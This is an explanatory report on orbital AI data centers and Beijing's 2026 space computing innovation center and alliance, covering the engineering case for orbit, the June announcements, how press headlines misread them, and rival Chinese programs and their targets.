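# Beijing's 2026 alliance of chip and satellite makers for AI data centers in orbit

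## What is an orbital AI data center, and why would anyone build one?

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of satellites working as one system (a constellation), used mainly for computing, including work sent from the ground. It runs on solar power and radiates its waste heat as infrared light. The computing hardware in orbit so far is tiny compared with a large data center on Earth, but SpaceX, Google and several Chinese organizations plan much bigger systems. In June 2026 the city of Beijing approved an innovation center for the field, and Western headlines presented the alliance around it as a Chinese drive to build AI data centers in orbit.

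Chinese officials generally use a wider term, space computing. Xinhua's *Beijing Approves Space Computing Industry Innovation Center* (2026) defines it as data processing, storage, analysis and decision-making on satellites and space stations. The term covers both a satellite that deletes its own cloudy photographs and a fleet that would take over the work of a data center on the ground.

### From sunlight to an answer

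A chatbot running in orbit would answer questions using electricity made from sunlight. At Earth's distance from the Sun, each square meter facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, assumes that about 300 watts of that can be turned into electricity.

A satellite's orbit determines how steadily its solar panels produce power. At 550 km, in low Earth orbit (about 200 to 2,000 km), a satellite circles Earth in about 95 minutes and can spend up to 36 of them in Earth's shadow, running on batteries. A sun-synchronous orbit passes near the poles, and the pull of Earth's equatorial bulge rotates its plane once a year, in step with the Sun. In the dawn-dusk version, the satellite follows the line between day and night, so it is in sunlight almost all the time. *Space AI Infrastructure* (Wang, Huang and colleagues,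 2026) gives typical altitudes of 700 to 1,200 km for this orbit, where a signal takes at least 5 to 8 milliseconds to go up and back. The round trip to geostationary orbit, at 35,786 km, takes about 240 milliseconds.

In the system that Wang and colleagues propose, a user's question first reaches a communications satellite overhead. Control software then routes it to a nearby satellite with some AI chips, if the model is small enough, or to a cluster of computing satellites in the dawn-dusk orbit. Lasers carry the question between satellites. The chips process the question and generate the reply one token (roughly a fragment of a word) at a time, and each token starts back toward the user as soon as it is ready. When the communications satellite moves out of range, another takes over the delivery without restarting the job.

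Running a finished model like this is called inference. Training, which produces the model from data, is much harder to spread over satellites, because at the largest scale thousands of chips have to keep exchanging intermediate results. Distance also slows inference when a model is too large for one satellite. Wang and colleagues calculate that if neighboring satellites are about 4,900 km apart, as they might be in an ordinary constellation, passing work between them adds at least 16 milliseconds to every token.

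Google's engineers would get around this by flying the satellites close together. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) describe a cluster of 81 satellites within a 1 km radius, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. This shortens the delay to around a microsecond. But each link would have to carry about 10 terabits per second, and commercial laser links carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second. A bench test at Google reached 0.8 terabits per second each way.

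The reply comes down by radio or laser, and the link carries less data than its peak rate suggests. A laser that peaks at 200 gigabits per second, a rate NASA demonstrated in 2023, averages only about 26 in Turyshev's model, which allows for clouds and for the time when no ground station is in view. For a one-megawatt system running at 80% load, that leaves about 15 gigabytes of traffic per kilowatt-hour of computing. This is ample for chat text, because a five-kilobyte reply would reach the limit only if generating it took little more than one joule, and large models use far more. Jobs that constantly pull data from storage on the ground need more than the link can carry, and Turyshev considers them poor candidates for orbit.

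Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat. On Earth, air and water carry that heat out of the building. In orbit, pipes or metal carry it from the chips to radiators, which are panels that emit it as infrared light.

### Three projects under one name

News reports often merge three kinds of project whose power needs differ by a factor of up to a million.

The most modest kind of orbital data center is a satellite that processes its own images. According to Wang and colleagues, a single high-resolution Earth-observation satellite can take one to two terabytes of pictures a day. Its radio link, at 220 megabits per second, would need 10 to 20 hours to send them all, and ground stations are in range only for short passes. It therefore helps to sort the pictures on board. The European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1 did this with a neural network that filtered out cloudy images before transmission. A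 few kilowatts are enough for this work, since the chips share an ordinary satellite's power supply.

A shared computing service in orbit runs work for many users. One way to build it is to add chips to a communications constellation, which already has ground stations, laser links and control staff. In *AI Infrastructure in Space*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count a satellite with chips as infrastructure only if its operators can load, update, schedule, monitor and recover AI models on it, in coordination with other satellites and the ground. They find that existing projects have shown parts of this but no complete system. They work at Peking University and at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, which co-leads the new Beijing center. A shared service needs kilowatts to perhaps a few hundred kilowatts per satellite, and megawatts for a fleet. For example, a thousand satellites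 that each give one kilowatt to computing supply a megawatt in total.

Replacing data centers on the ground would take gigawatts of power. American data centers drew an average of 20 gigawatts in 2023, and Turyshev uses projections of 37 to 66 gigawatts for 2028. One gigawatt in orbit would take 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each, with about 5.6 square kilometers of solar panels in total. *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space* (Goldman, 2026) cites a professor's figure of roughly one square kilometer. That cannot be right, because only 1.36 gigawatts of sunlight fall on that area and panels convert about a fifth of it.

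The term "data center" is already used for satellites far below gigawatt scale. In McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*, Philip Johnston, who heads the American startup Starcloud, said of the company's first satellite that "calling it a data center is a stretch." The ladder below shows why. For the OneWeb and Starlink internet satellites, the figure covers the whole spacecraft.

| System | Power | Status | Source |
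|---|---|---|---|
| OneWeb satellite | 0.8 kW | In orbit | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues |
| Starcloud's first satellite | about 1 kW | Launched November 2025 | McKinsey |
| Starlink v2 mini satellite | about 28 kW (estimate) | In orbit | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues |
| SpaceX's AI satellite | 120 kW for computing, about one rack of Nvidia chips | Proposed | Wang and colleagues |
| Starcloud 3 | about 200 kW | Planned for 2028 | McKinsey |
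| All US data centers, 2023 average | 20,100,000 kW | In operation | Turyshev |

Success with small orbital computing projects is weak evidence that large data centers would succeed there, and not only because of the difference in size. A satellite that sorts its own pictures is useful because it processes them where they are taken. A service on a communications constellation uses equipment that someone else has paid for. A data center for users on Earth has neither advantage, so it has to cost less than one on the ground. For this reason, Turyshev rates on-board processing and computing on communications satellites as credible early uses, but thinks orbital data centers could replace those on the ground only under narrow conditions, above all very cheap launch and satellite construction. Jermaine Gutierrez of the European Space Policy Institute, in TRT World's *The new space race* (2026),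 expects platforms below one megawatt in the late 2020s and early 2030s, and gigawatt platforms in the 2040s at the earliest.

### Why TOPS are not FLOPS

Companies usually rate computing satellites in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or POPS (quadrillions; 1 POPS is 1,000 TOPS), while supercomputer ratings use FLOPS (floating-point operations per second). These units count different kinds of operations, so a constellation with 1 POPS is not directly comparable to a supercomputer with one petaFLOPS, even though both perform a quadrillion operations per second.

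The standard supercomputer ranking times machines on 64-bit numbers, which hold almost 16 decimal digits. Simulations of weather or orbits need that accuracy because small errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate much rougher arithmetic, so AI chips use shorter numbers, often with 8 bits, which allow only 256 values. Long multiplication of two 8-bit numbers takes 64 one-bit products, while two 64-bit floating-point numbers take about 2,800 because each has 53 significant bits. A chip can therefore do many more 8-bit operations with the same silicon area and power. Li and colleagues point out that reduced precision is one of the main ways AI chips save energy.

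TOPS can't be converted to FLOPS at a fixed rate, because chips differ in how much circuitry they devote to each kind of number. A fair comparison needs figures at the same precision and at a rate the hardware can sustain. TOPS figures are normally peak rates, and Li and colleagues stress that a satellite's battery and temperature determine how much of that peak is usable at a given moment.

### The case for orbit

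The argument for orbital data centers is mostly about electricity. A solar panel in the right orbit has no night, clouds or air above it, and can collect up to eight times as much solar energy in a year as one at middle latitudes on Earth, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. They think the band of dawn-dusk orbits has room for terawatts of computing. SpaceX promises "near-constant solar power with little operating or maintenance costs" in its application to the American communications regulator, quoted by GeekWire.

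Speed may be the better argument for building in orbit. In *Why we should train AI in space* (2024), Starcloud's founders Feilden, Oltean and Johnston warned that Western utilities, slowed by planning restrictions, could not build fast enough for AI. Turyshev agrees that data centers on the ground are often limited more by the wait for a grid connection, transmission lines and equipment than by the amount of energy available over a year. A satellite avoids that wait but has to wait for a rocket.

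Orbital data centers would also save land and water. TRT World puts the water use of an average 100-megawatt American data center at about two million liters a day, and a satellite uses none. Officials in Beijing make the same points and add others. *Nation to advance space computing industry amid global race for tech edge* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, cites Xie Lina, an expert at a government think tank, who praises both the solar power and the absence of air or water cooling. Xie also says that computing in orbit can cut the processing time for disaster warnings from hours to seconds. Satellites can provide that benefit by processing their own images, without gigawatt-scale data centers in orbit.

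Chips cost about as much in orbit as on the ground, so moving a data center to orbit can save money only on power, cooling and buildings. Gutierrez notes that the environmental gain is also smaller if the data center on the ground already has clean electricity and efficient cooling.

Headlines often call orbital data centers "grid-free," which means only that the satellites make their own power. The ground stations that communicate with them still need electricity, as do the factories that make their chips. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* points out that companies can also run data centers on Earth off-grid, with gas, solar panels and batteries, if they accept a higher price.

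Against the case for orbit stand four obstacles:

- Heat can leave a satellite only by radiation, which takes large panels; a vacuum is a good insulator, and the "cooler operations" that some reports promise do not come free.
- Charged particles flip bits in chips and slowly wear them out.
- Rockets have to lift everything, and Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kg of spacecraft for each kilowatt of computing.
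- Technicians cannot walk in to swap a dead processor, yet Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, expects a one-megawatt cluster to need about 400 service jobs a year, most of them planned replacements of aging hardware.

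## What did Beijing announce in June 2026?

The city of Beijing announced a center to coordinate research on space computing, and an alliance of organizations interested in working with it. It did not announce an orbital data center. The news came in two parts, four weeks apart. Some reports combined them, and others confused the center with a different institute that companies had just set up in the city.

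### From approval to opening

The first step, the approval of a space computing center, was announced on June 1 at a conference in Haidian district on the satellite Internet of Things. This industry uses satellites to connect sensors in places without mobile coverage, such as fishing boats at sea and remote pipelines. Guo (2026) reports in *Beijing's first space computing center approved in Haidian* that the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, a department of the city government, approved the center. Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (BUPT) would lead it together with companies, and the district would provide support.

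Xinhua's English report on June 3 was a digest of a Chinese article in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *北京首个太空算力产业创新中心成立*, by 华 (2026). Only the Chinese article mentions that the organizers planned to open the Center formally at a space computing conference on June 29 and 30, and to set up an expert committee and an industry alliance at the same time.

That timetable helps settle conflicting dates for the unveiling and the founding of the alliance. The city's own account confirms 华's report that both took place at the end of June. *The Beijing Space Computing Industry Innovation Center has been officially unveiled* (2026), an article about the same conference on the trade site Taibo, dates both to June 1. Taibo probably mistook a description of the planned structure for a founding ceremony.

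The Center opened on June 29 at the space computing forum of the Global Digital Economy Conference, also in Haidian. The fullest official account in English is the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center Unveiled* (2026). By then the organizers had dropped the word "industry" from the Center's name. They described it as China's first space computing innovation center devoted to linking the whole supply chain, which is a narrower claim than being the country's first institute for space computing.

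### Who runs the Center, and who has joined?

The Center follows what its founders call a "company + alliance" model. The company, Beijing Tiansuan Xinglian Technology, operates the Center, according to *Beijing launches space computing innovation center, first in nation* (Zhang and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The alliance is meant to bring in other organizations.

The Center grew out of an existing university program. Its director, Wang Shangguang, is also dean of BUPT's School of Computer Science and the founder of Tiansuan, a constellation of research satellites that shares its name with the operating company. In an interview with the Shanghai news site 上观新闻 (*从“连得上”到“算得动”，北京海淀商业航天加速成链*, 2026), Wang said that many parts of the Chinese supply chain were small, scattered, weak and slow. He said the Center would look for the weak links and strengthen them by doing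 joint research, bringing university inventions to market and nurturing startups, and would not compete with the industry's companies.

The Beijing Space Computing Innovation Alliance started with 108 "initial prospective members," in the city's English wording. The Chinese term refers to organizations that intend to join. Zhang and Li call the same 108 "founding member organizations," which makes the commitment sound firmer than it was.

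The published accounts do not list the Alliance's 108 members, but describe them as universities, research institutes, private companies and state-owned enterprises (some belonging to the central government). Zhang and Li name the satellite maker GalaxySpace, but as a member of the Center rather than the Alliance. The state telecom operator China Mobile presented its own space computing plans at the forum, but that does not establish that it is a member. Without a list, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 108 build chips, satellites or rockets, or how many are university departments.

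The expert committee is advisory and has 30 people, 12 of them members of China's national academies of science and engineering. Their fields include 6G communications, microprocessors and high-performance computing.

### The six work areas

The Center has divided its research into six areas, which run from the chip up to the customer:

1. Chips designed for space from the start, which the organizers call "space-native." They have to be very reliable and tolerate heat. A chip that can run hot is useful in orbit because a hot radiator sheds far more heat than a cool one of the same size.
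2. Computing payloads. A payload is the equipment that a satellite carries to do its job, in this case a small server. The Center wants payloads with very fast connections, which chips or satellites need in order to share one task.
3. Satellite platforms and ground testing. The platform is the rest of the satellite, including its solar panels, batteries and steering. Zhang and Li report that the Center will also build test facilities on the ground and open them to other companies.
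4. Large AI models that can work with little electricity. This involves fitting the model and the chip to each other, since a satellite cannot simply draw more power.
5. A cloud platform that spans space and ground. It would send commands to satellites through ground stations, and assign each job to a processor in orbit or on Earth.
6. Applications and services. The Center would test uses such as city management, and sell computing in orbit to customers.

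In Xinhua's version of the list, the sixth area is "service-oriented and tokenized operations." The tokens are almost certainly those of language models, not cryptocurrency. AI companies on the ground already charge by the token, so customers pay for the text a model handles instead of renting a machine. The Center seems to want the same for satellites. Its later cloud software has a "token operation" layer next to the layer that provides language models, which fits this reading.

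An orbital data center would need progress in all six areas, but so would a satellite that only sorts its own photographs, except perhaps in billing. It is therefore unclear from the list which of the two the Center is mainly working toward.

Of these reports, only Taibo's gives numerical targets. The table lists them, with a rough conversion into the equivalent number of Chenguang-1 satellites, a test model from another Beijing group. The Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) article *太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台上线运行 北京面向全国开放卫星在轨算力* (2026) gives Chenguang-1's computing capacity as 25,000 TOPS at 4-bit precision and its maximum power as 6 kilowatts.

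| Year | Computing target | "Reach rate" | Intended use | Satellites like Chenguang-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 200 P | 15% | City management | 8 |
| 2029 | 3,000 P | 50% | 6G communications | 120 |
| 2030 | 30,000 P | 90% | Commercial computing service | 1,200 |

The conversion assumes that "P" stands for POPS at the same 4-bit precision, which Taibo does not specify. On that assumption, the 2030 fleet would have a maximum power of about 7 megawatts. If the Center measures computing at a higher precision, it would need several times as many satellites, but their total power would still be far below a gigawatt. Taibo also does not define the "reach rate", which may be the share of places or times at which a user can connect to a computing satellite.

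These targets are somewhat credible, even though Taibo got the date of the unveiling wrong. Its description of the six areas matches the one the city published a month later almost phrase for phrase, so the reporter probably worked from the Center's own material. But the city's account of the opening does not include the targets, so they are best read as early ambitions of the Center that the city has not publicly adopted.

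### What came out on June 29

Besides the Center's development plan, the organizers presented three pieces of working infrastructure or software. 北京青年报's *北京太空算力创新中心落地海淀* (2026) tells who made two of them.

BUPT led work on an open-source standard framework for satellite operating systems. An operating system manages a computer's hardware, so programs do not have to be written for one particular machine. Satellites have mostly lacked a common one, so software for one model may not run on another. The framework sets out shared interfaces for starting programs, dividing up computing resources and passing tasks between satellites. It comes with simulation tools, including digital twins, which are software copies of satellites used for testing on the ground. Its value will depend on whether satellite makers outside the university adopt it.

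The Tiansuan constellation, which had launched eight satellites by then, gained ground stations in Beijing and in Hefei, a city in eastern China. It already had one in the east and one in the south. More stations mean more chances to send up a program and collect the results.

The third item was a test version of a service platform from 一苇宇航 (Yiwei Aerospace). A customer defines a computing task, tries it in simulation, has it run on a satellite and gets the results back. Companies could then test their software in orbit without arranging their own satellite mission.

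All of this was software or ground equipment. The official accounts of the opening don't give a budget for the Center, a number of satellites to build or a target for power in orbit, and they don't mention any binding duties for the Alliance's members. Su Guobin, deputy head of the bureau that approved the Center, promised targeted policy support, but 证券日报's *北京加码布局太空算力产业* (2026), a report in Securities Daily, gives no amount.

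Haidian plans to have more than 1,000 satellites in orbit by 2030, according to 华, but that goal covers the district's whole satellite industry, not just the Center. The district also has investment funds worth billions of yuan that can back space startups, but 上观新闻 does not describe any of that money as set aside for the Center. Wang told the site that he worried less about financing than about whether engineers could solve the main problems soon enough. He gave space-grade chips and scheduling work across thousands of satellites as examples.

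### Do the headlines hold up?

The best-known English account is Tom's Hardware's *China unifies tech sector to build grid-free orbiting satellite AI data centers*. Its headline also mentions "Beijing's forced chip and satellite alliance" and dates it to a week before Elon Musk revealed AI1, SpaceX's planned computing satellite. The article appeared before the opening on June 29 and relied largely on Xinhua's report.

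A bureau of the Beijing city government approved the Center. Tom's Hardware attributes the approval to "the Chinese government," an easy mistake because journalists routinely use "Beijing" to mean the national government, and Xinhua's own headline began "Beijing approves." Xinhua's first sentence, however, makes clear that this is the capital city's first such center. *Chinese cities make forays into space computing* (2026), published by China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), reports new institutes or joint centers in Tianjin and Chengdu as well. Although the city founded the Center, the national government does encourage the field. In April, the industry ministry (MIIT) said that it would support early research and the "orderly development" of the industry.

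The Alliance is one of several groups trying to organize the sector, and not the only one in Beijing, so a unified sector is still more a hope than a fact. By June 12, a new committee of the China Computer Industry Association had received more than 100 applications, 刘 (2026) reported in *太空算力“星”途* for Shanghai Securities News. Ding Botao of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences told the newspaper that the rush of new bodies reflected official worry about fragmentation. Ding expects them to help with planning and pooling resources, and thinks it normal for several approaches to compete this early.

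The official texts contain no evidence that companies were "forced" to take part. Tom's Hardware writes that China is "making multiple companies work together," but cites no order or legal duty. The alliance was described as having prospective members, which suggests that joining is voluntary. *太空算力，将数据中心搬上天* (2026), a July article in People's Daily (人民日报), also points that way. It reports that more than ten companies, including GalaxySpace, the rocket maker LandSpace and the telecom supplier ZTE, had volunteered to tackle a list of ten research problems in space computing. Informal pressure is still possible, though Tom's Hardware doesn't report any. State-owned companies answer to the government, and private space companies depend on it for licenses and contracts, so an invitation from the city may be hard to turn down.

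The term "data centers" is partly right. The Center's program includes cloud services and large AI models, and the title of the People's Daily article translates as "Space computing: moving data centers into the sky," so the idea is not a Western invention. But Wang, who runs the Center, told 上观新闻 that space computing is more than moving data centers off the ground. Xinhua tied the Center to the satellite Internet of Things, and its list of research areas mentions electricity only in connection with the shortage of it on board. The promise of a data center free of "Earth-bound energy sources" comes from Tom's Hardware.

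Tom's Hardware took "a week before" from a post on X by the research firm SemiAnalysis. That timing would fit the approval announced on June 1, but the Alliance itself did not start until June 29, about three weeks after the AI1 reveal. The order of the two announcements is weak evidence that either side was reacting to the other. Tom's Hardware also notes that Musk had been talking about computing in space since November, and that SpaceX had applied in February for permission to launch up to a million satellites. China Mobile dates its own work on space computing to 2023.

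Finally, Tom's Hardware seems to have treated two organizations as one. It mentions a "Space Intelligent Computing Research Institute," which is the name of the E-Town institute, a separate body in a manufacturing zone in the south of the city. Securities Daily and People's Daily both distinguish the institute from the Center. The institute's founders include GalaxySpace, LandSpace and the memory-chip maker CXMT, according to cislunarspace.cn's *Beijing Yizhuang convenes space-computing symposium with BOE, Galaxy Space, LandSpace and others* (2026). "Chip and satellite alliance" is a fair description of that group, which may be the source of the phrase.

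Other outlets made similar mistakes. cislunarspace.cn calls the Center and the institute parallel projects, yet presents a meeting of the institute's founders as the next step for the Center. *China launches space computing hub as SpaceX gears up for historic IPO* (Jiang, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, presents the city's E-Town institute as a national one, as Tom's Hardware did with the Center.

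### From June to December

Since the opening, most of the news has been about software for sharing satellites. On August 30, BUPT announced that a space computing cloud it leads had moved from trials to regular service for experiments in orbit. *全球首个太空算力云实现常态化在轨试验服务* (何, 2026) reports that the cloud had served more than 100 users and completed several hundred computing jobs. That is only a few jobs per user, as one would expect from a test facility.

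何 also reports that the service covered more than 10%, but does not say of what. If this is the same measure as Taibo's "reach rate," the Center was already more than two-thirds of the way to its 15% target for 2027. The energy efficiency was 10 tokens per joule, so a satellite using one kilowatt for the service would produce 10,000 tokens a second. But 何 does not name the language model, and small models use much less energy per token than large ones.

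On October 30, the Center released a broader cloud platform, which manages satellites and ground processors as a single pool. The Beijing News (新京报) article *天地一体化太空算力云平台在京发布 覆盖40余颗卫星算力资源* (2026) puts the number of satellites at more than 40. Most of them probably belong to other operators, since Tiansuan had launched only eight by June. A company can upload an AI model, run it in orbit and get the results back through the platform. This is the clearest sign so far that the Center can do the coordinating job the city gave it, although the article does not report how much computing time the satellites' owners have agreed to share.

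The Center also started a public service platform that day with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT. This gave the city project a partner in the national government's research system. The platform will work on standards and testing, and match suppliers with customers.

The Alliance has been less visible. The August and October reports credit the work to BUPT, the Center and their partners, and do not mention the Alliance. In late November, 北京青年报 reported that a different Beijing group, the space data center consortium behind Chenguang-1, had grown from 24 members to 54. That consortium is about a year old and, unlike the Alliance, has "data center" in its name and its own satellite in orbit. It plans a second test satellite and research on assembling structures in space.

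## Which other Chinese bodies are involved, and who pays?

National institutions set the direction for China's work on space computing, while cities, research institutes and companies plan the satellites. The largest sum in the news is about $8.4 billion in bank credit that Orbital Chenguang, a company backed by the city of Beijing, can draw on as loans. The company has a test satellite in orbit and plans to have a gigawatt of computing in space by 2035. That plan is much closer to what Western headlines described than the Center's program is.

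### The national plan and CASC's gigawatt

China adopted its 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March. SpaceNews' *China builds institutional framework for space computing push* (2026) summarizes the relevant goal as a service system, in space and on the ground, that combines communication, navigation, sensing and computing. This gives computing satellites a place in national policy. But the wording covers both orbital data centers and satellites that sort their own photographs, and the goal includes no power target.

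The national gigawatt target comes from CASC, the state's main space contractor. Laurie Chen's *China plans space‑based AI data centres, challenging Musk's SpaceX ambitions* (2026) quotes CASC's promise to "construct gigawatt-class space digital-intelligence infrastructure" within five years. A CASC policy document from December 2025 gives 2030 as the date for an industrial-scale, solar-powered "Space Cloud". These goals are part of a state-owned company's development plan, though the headline attributes them to China. The plan also includes suborbital flights for tourists.

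A gigawatt by 2030 would be very fast, since even Orbital Chenguang does not expect to reach that level until 2035. CASC's own role is also unclear. China in Space's *China Seriously Backs Space-Based Compute With Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed* suggests that CASC might build on its work on orbital solar power stations or mainly organize commercial companies. Until CASC announces satellites, its target is better read as a research direction than as a construction schedule.

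The industry ministry, MIIT, has been more cautious. Zhao Ce, an official in its information and communications development department, told a conference in April that space computing faced pressing challenges and should grow steadily and in an orderly way, Global Times reported. According to CCPIT, the ministry has promised to develop standards for hardware, software, networking and security, and to support products such as radiation-resistant chips and laser links. Ma reported that further policies were on the way.

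### Why are there two national committees?

MIIT backs two national committees for space computing, which started within about two months of each other. The Space Computing Power Professional Committee started at that April conference in E-Town, the manufacturing zone in southern Beijing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the MIIT research institute that later became a partner of the Center, initiated it. The committee is supposed to coordinate research on AI chips, laser links, cooling and solar power; prepare standards; and find pilot projects in areas such as disaster response.

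The Space Computing Working Committee belongs to the China Computer Industry Association and first met on June 3, with Wang Jianyu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as chairman. MIIT's Electronic Information Department guides it. Its applicants work on radiation-hardened chips, computers, power and cooling systems, satellites and rockets. SpaceNews considers it more focused on hardware than the CAICT committee, which it considers more concerned with standards, applications and links to ground networks. Both committees, however, deal with chips and cooling.

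SpaceNews describes such overlap as characteristic of Chinese industrial policy. Ministries have departments for different industries, and each department works through its own institutes and associations. Space computing needs both electronics and telecom networks, so the MIIT departments for both have a reason to organize it. Beijing's city government has similar overlap. Its economy bureau approved the Center, its science and technology commission supports Orbital Chenguang, and the E-Town zone has its own institute.

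Companies have little reason to join only one of these bodies, since joining costs little and any of them might lead to a contract. GalaxySpace is a member of the Center and a founder of the E-Town institute, and has also volunteered to work on a list of shared research problems. Adding up the Alliance's 108 prospective members, the computer association's 100 applicants and the 54 members of Orbital Chenguang's consortium would therefore probably count many organizations more than once.

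A common standard is probably the most useful thing a committee can produce. With compatible laser links and software, one company's satellite can pass a job to another's. Chinese industry associations can issue voluntary standards, but only the government can make a standard mandatory.

Public bodies can also provide test sites that startups could not afford alone. E-Town's Rocket Street, which opened in January, has 145,000 square meters of floor space for testing, research and manufacturing, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Rocket Street Completed and Officially Put into Operation* (2026). Conferences help companies find money. The April conference drew more than 1,000 participants, including investment firms.

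The committee cannot order its members to build satellites, which is the expensive part, or guarantee them customers. National regulators issue launch permits and assign radio frequencies. This division of labor fits the government's general approach to commercial spaceflight. Its 2025 to 2027 plan for the industry calls for combining "efficient markets and an assertive government," in a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. In practice, the state sets priorities and pays for some shared facilities, and companies compete to build the hardware.

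### The E-Town institute

The E-Town institute has far fewer members than the Alliance but a more definite goal, which is to launch a satellite. Its lead founder is the National Information Technology Application Innovation Park, which MIIT and the city set up in 2019, according to Jiang. The park is part of a national effort to replace foreign chips and software with Chinese ones. Through the park, the institute has ties to the ministry as well as the city.

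cislunarspace.cn's *Beijing Space Intelligence Computing Research Institute Registered in Beijing Yizhuang* names the companies behind it. They include the screen maker BOE and the memory-chip maker CXMT, along with GalaxySpace and two rocket companies, LandSpace and Galactic Energy. The rocket companies have an obvious interest, because an orbital data center would need a great many launches. The institute plans research on chips, laser links, power and cooling, connections to ground networks, and security standards. The reports on its founding do not give a budget.

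They also disagree about when its pilot satellite is due. Jiang gives the end of 2028, based on a notice from the Beijing Association for Science and Technology, while cislunarspace.cn gives "before 2028." The two deadlines can differ by a single character in Chinese, so a translation error is the likely cause, and the end of 2028 is the safer date to use.

The institute's founders met officials of the E-Town zone on June 3 and promised engineers for the joint work. Shares in China Satellite, a manufacturer, rose more than 8% during trading that day. The Center, which is in Haidian district, plans to work on chips, payloads and satellite platforms as well as algorithms. cislunarspace.cn's conclusion that Haidian would write the algorithms while E-Town built the satellites is therefore too simple.

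The April conference in E-Town may help explain why reporters confused the two. It launched both the CAICT committee and preparations for a "Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center," the name the Center in Haidian later took. The economy bureau that approved the Center co-hosted the conference.

### Programs outside Beijing

Outside Beijing, the largest plan with published dates is in Chengdu, where the satellite company ADA Space wants a network of 2,800 satellites. Deng (2026) reports in *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network* that 2,400 of them would run AI models and 400 would train them. MIIT's center for small and medium-sized companies worked with ADA Space on a cloud service platform that opened in March.

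Shanghai's best-known project is Oriental Tiansuan's Pearl constellation, which the company announced in September. The shared name alone doesn't link the company to BUPT's Tiansuan satellites, since "tiansuan" just means computing in the sky. On October 14 the company's first six computing payloads reached orbit, each with a peak of about 2 petaFLOPS and 16 terabytes of storage, according to a company statement in 上海科技's *太空计算“明珠星座”计划启航，上海东方天算6台太空计算载荷首发入轨* (2026).

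The launch shows how far the regional programs depend on each other. Its six payloads came from Shanghai and flew on satellites that ADA Space had built in Chengdu, on a rocket from LandSpace, one of the founders of the Beijing institute. The payloads are nowhere near a gigawatt, although the full title of *China's space-computing race moves beyond single satellites* (Yu, 2026), published a month before the launch, includes the words "Shanghai's gigawatt-scale AI ambition lands in orbit."

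Tianjin and its neighbors mostly contribute computing centers and factories. In May, the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin formed a consortium to develop computing payloads, software and flexible solar panels for satellites. On September 12, four areas in Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei province launched an initiative for a "space computing power corridor." According to Yicai's *Beijing, Tianjin, Hebei to Co-Build Space Computing Power Industry Ecosystem* (2026), Beijing's E-Town would make satellites and rockets, and Tianjin would link its supercomputers to computing in orbit. Xiong'an, a new city in Hebei, is home to the state company building a satellite internet network. Langfang, also in Hebei, would coordinate its data centers on the ground with computing in space. So far the corridor is an agreement to cooperate and has no satellites of its own.

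| Place | Lead organization | Stated plan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chengdu | ADA Space | 1,000 satellites and commercial service by 2030; 2,800 satellites by 2035 | CCPIT |
| Hangzhou | Zhejiang Lab, a research institute | Three-Body constellation of 1,000 satellites | SpaceNews |
| Shanghai | Oriental Tiansuan | Pearl constellation, with global coverage | 上海科技 |
| Tianjin | National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin | Joint development of payloads, software and solar panels | CCPIT |
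| Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei | Four development areas | Corridor for manufacturing and linked computing | Yicai |

### Orbital Chenguang and its gigawatt

Beijing had an orbital data center project before the Center was created. The Astro-future Institute of Space Technology, which the city's science and technology commission helped set up, leads the project. In late 2024 the institute created a company, Orbital Chenguang, to build and run the system. The institute controls the company, and Zhang Shancong heads both, according to 上海证券报's *太空算力真火，创企3个月融资已3轮*. English reports also call the company Orbital Twilight and "Beijing Rail Transit Chengguang," the latter because the Chinese word for orbit can also mean a railway track.

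The institute and the company also lead an innovation consortium, which divides the technical work among its members. For the first test satellite, one company supplied the laser terminal, another the electric thruster and a third the main electronics. The consortium is more tightly organized than the Alliance because its members had to finish a satellite.

The city presented the full plan at a conference on November 27, 2025. As Tang (2025), in *Beijing Institute to Build China’s First Space Computing Center*, reported, the satellites would fly in the dawn-dusk orbit, 700 to 800 km above Earth. Relay satellites would carry data to and from them, and a ground system would control both. The work has three stages:

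| Period | Main task | Target | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2027 | Power and cooling technology; first constellation | 200 kW and 1,000 POPS | Processing data from satellites |
| 2028–2030 | Assembly in orbit, lower costs; second constellation | 400,000 petaFLOPS | Processing data sent up from Earth |
| 2031–2035 | Mass production; docking satellites into large data centers | More than 1 GW | Space as a main place for computing |

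The table uses both POPS and petaFLOPS because the reports do. Tang gives the first target as 1,000 petaFLOPS, while 上海证券报 and Elaine Chen's *Beijing’s new frontier for AI computing is 800 kilometers above Earth* give 1,000 POPS. POPS is more likely to be right. The test satellite Chenguang-1 performs 25 POPS at 4-bit precision on up to 6 kilowatts, so 40 like it would provide 1,000 POPS on up to 240 kilowatts, close to the planned 200 kilowatts.

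Tang also compares the 2030 target to the capacity of all the data centers in China when the plan came out. This seems to overstate the target. An MIIT official quoted by Yicai said China had 2,185 exaFLOPS of AI computing in June 2026, up 177% in a year. That implies about 790 exaFLOPS in mid-2025, roughly twice the 2030 target of 400. If the target counts 4-bit operations and the ministry counts more precise ones, the gap is even wider.

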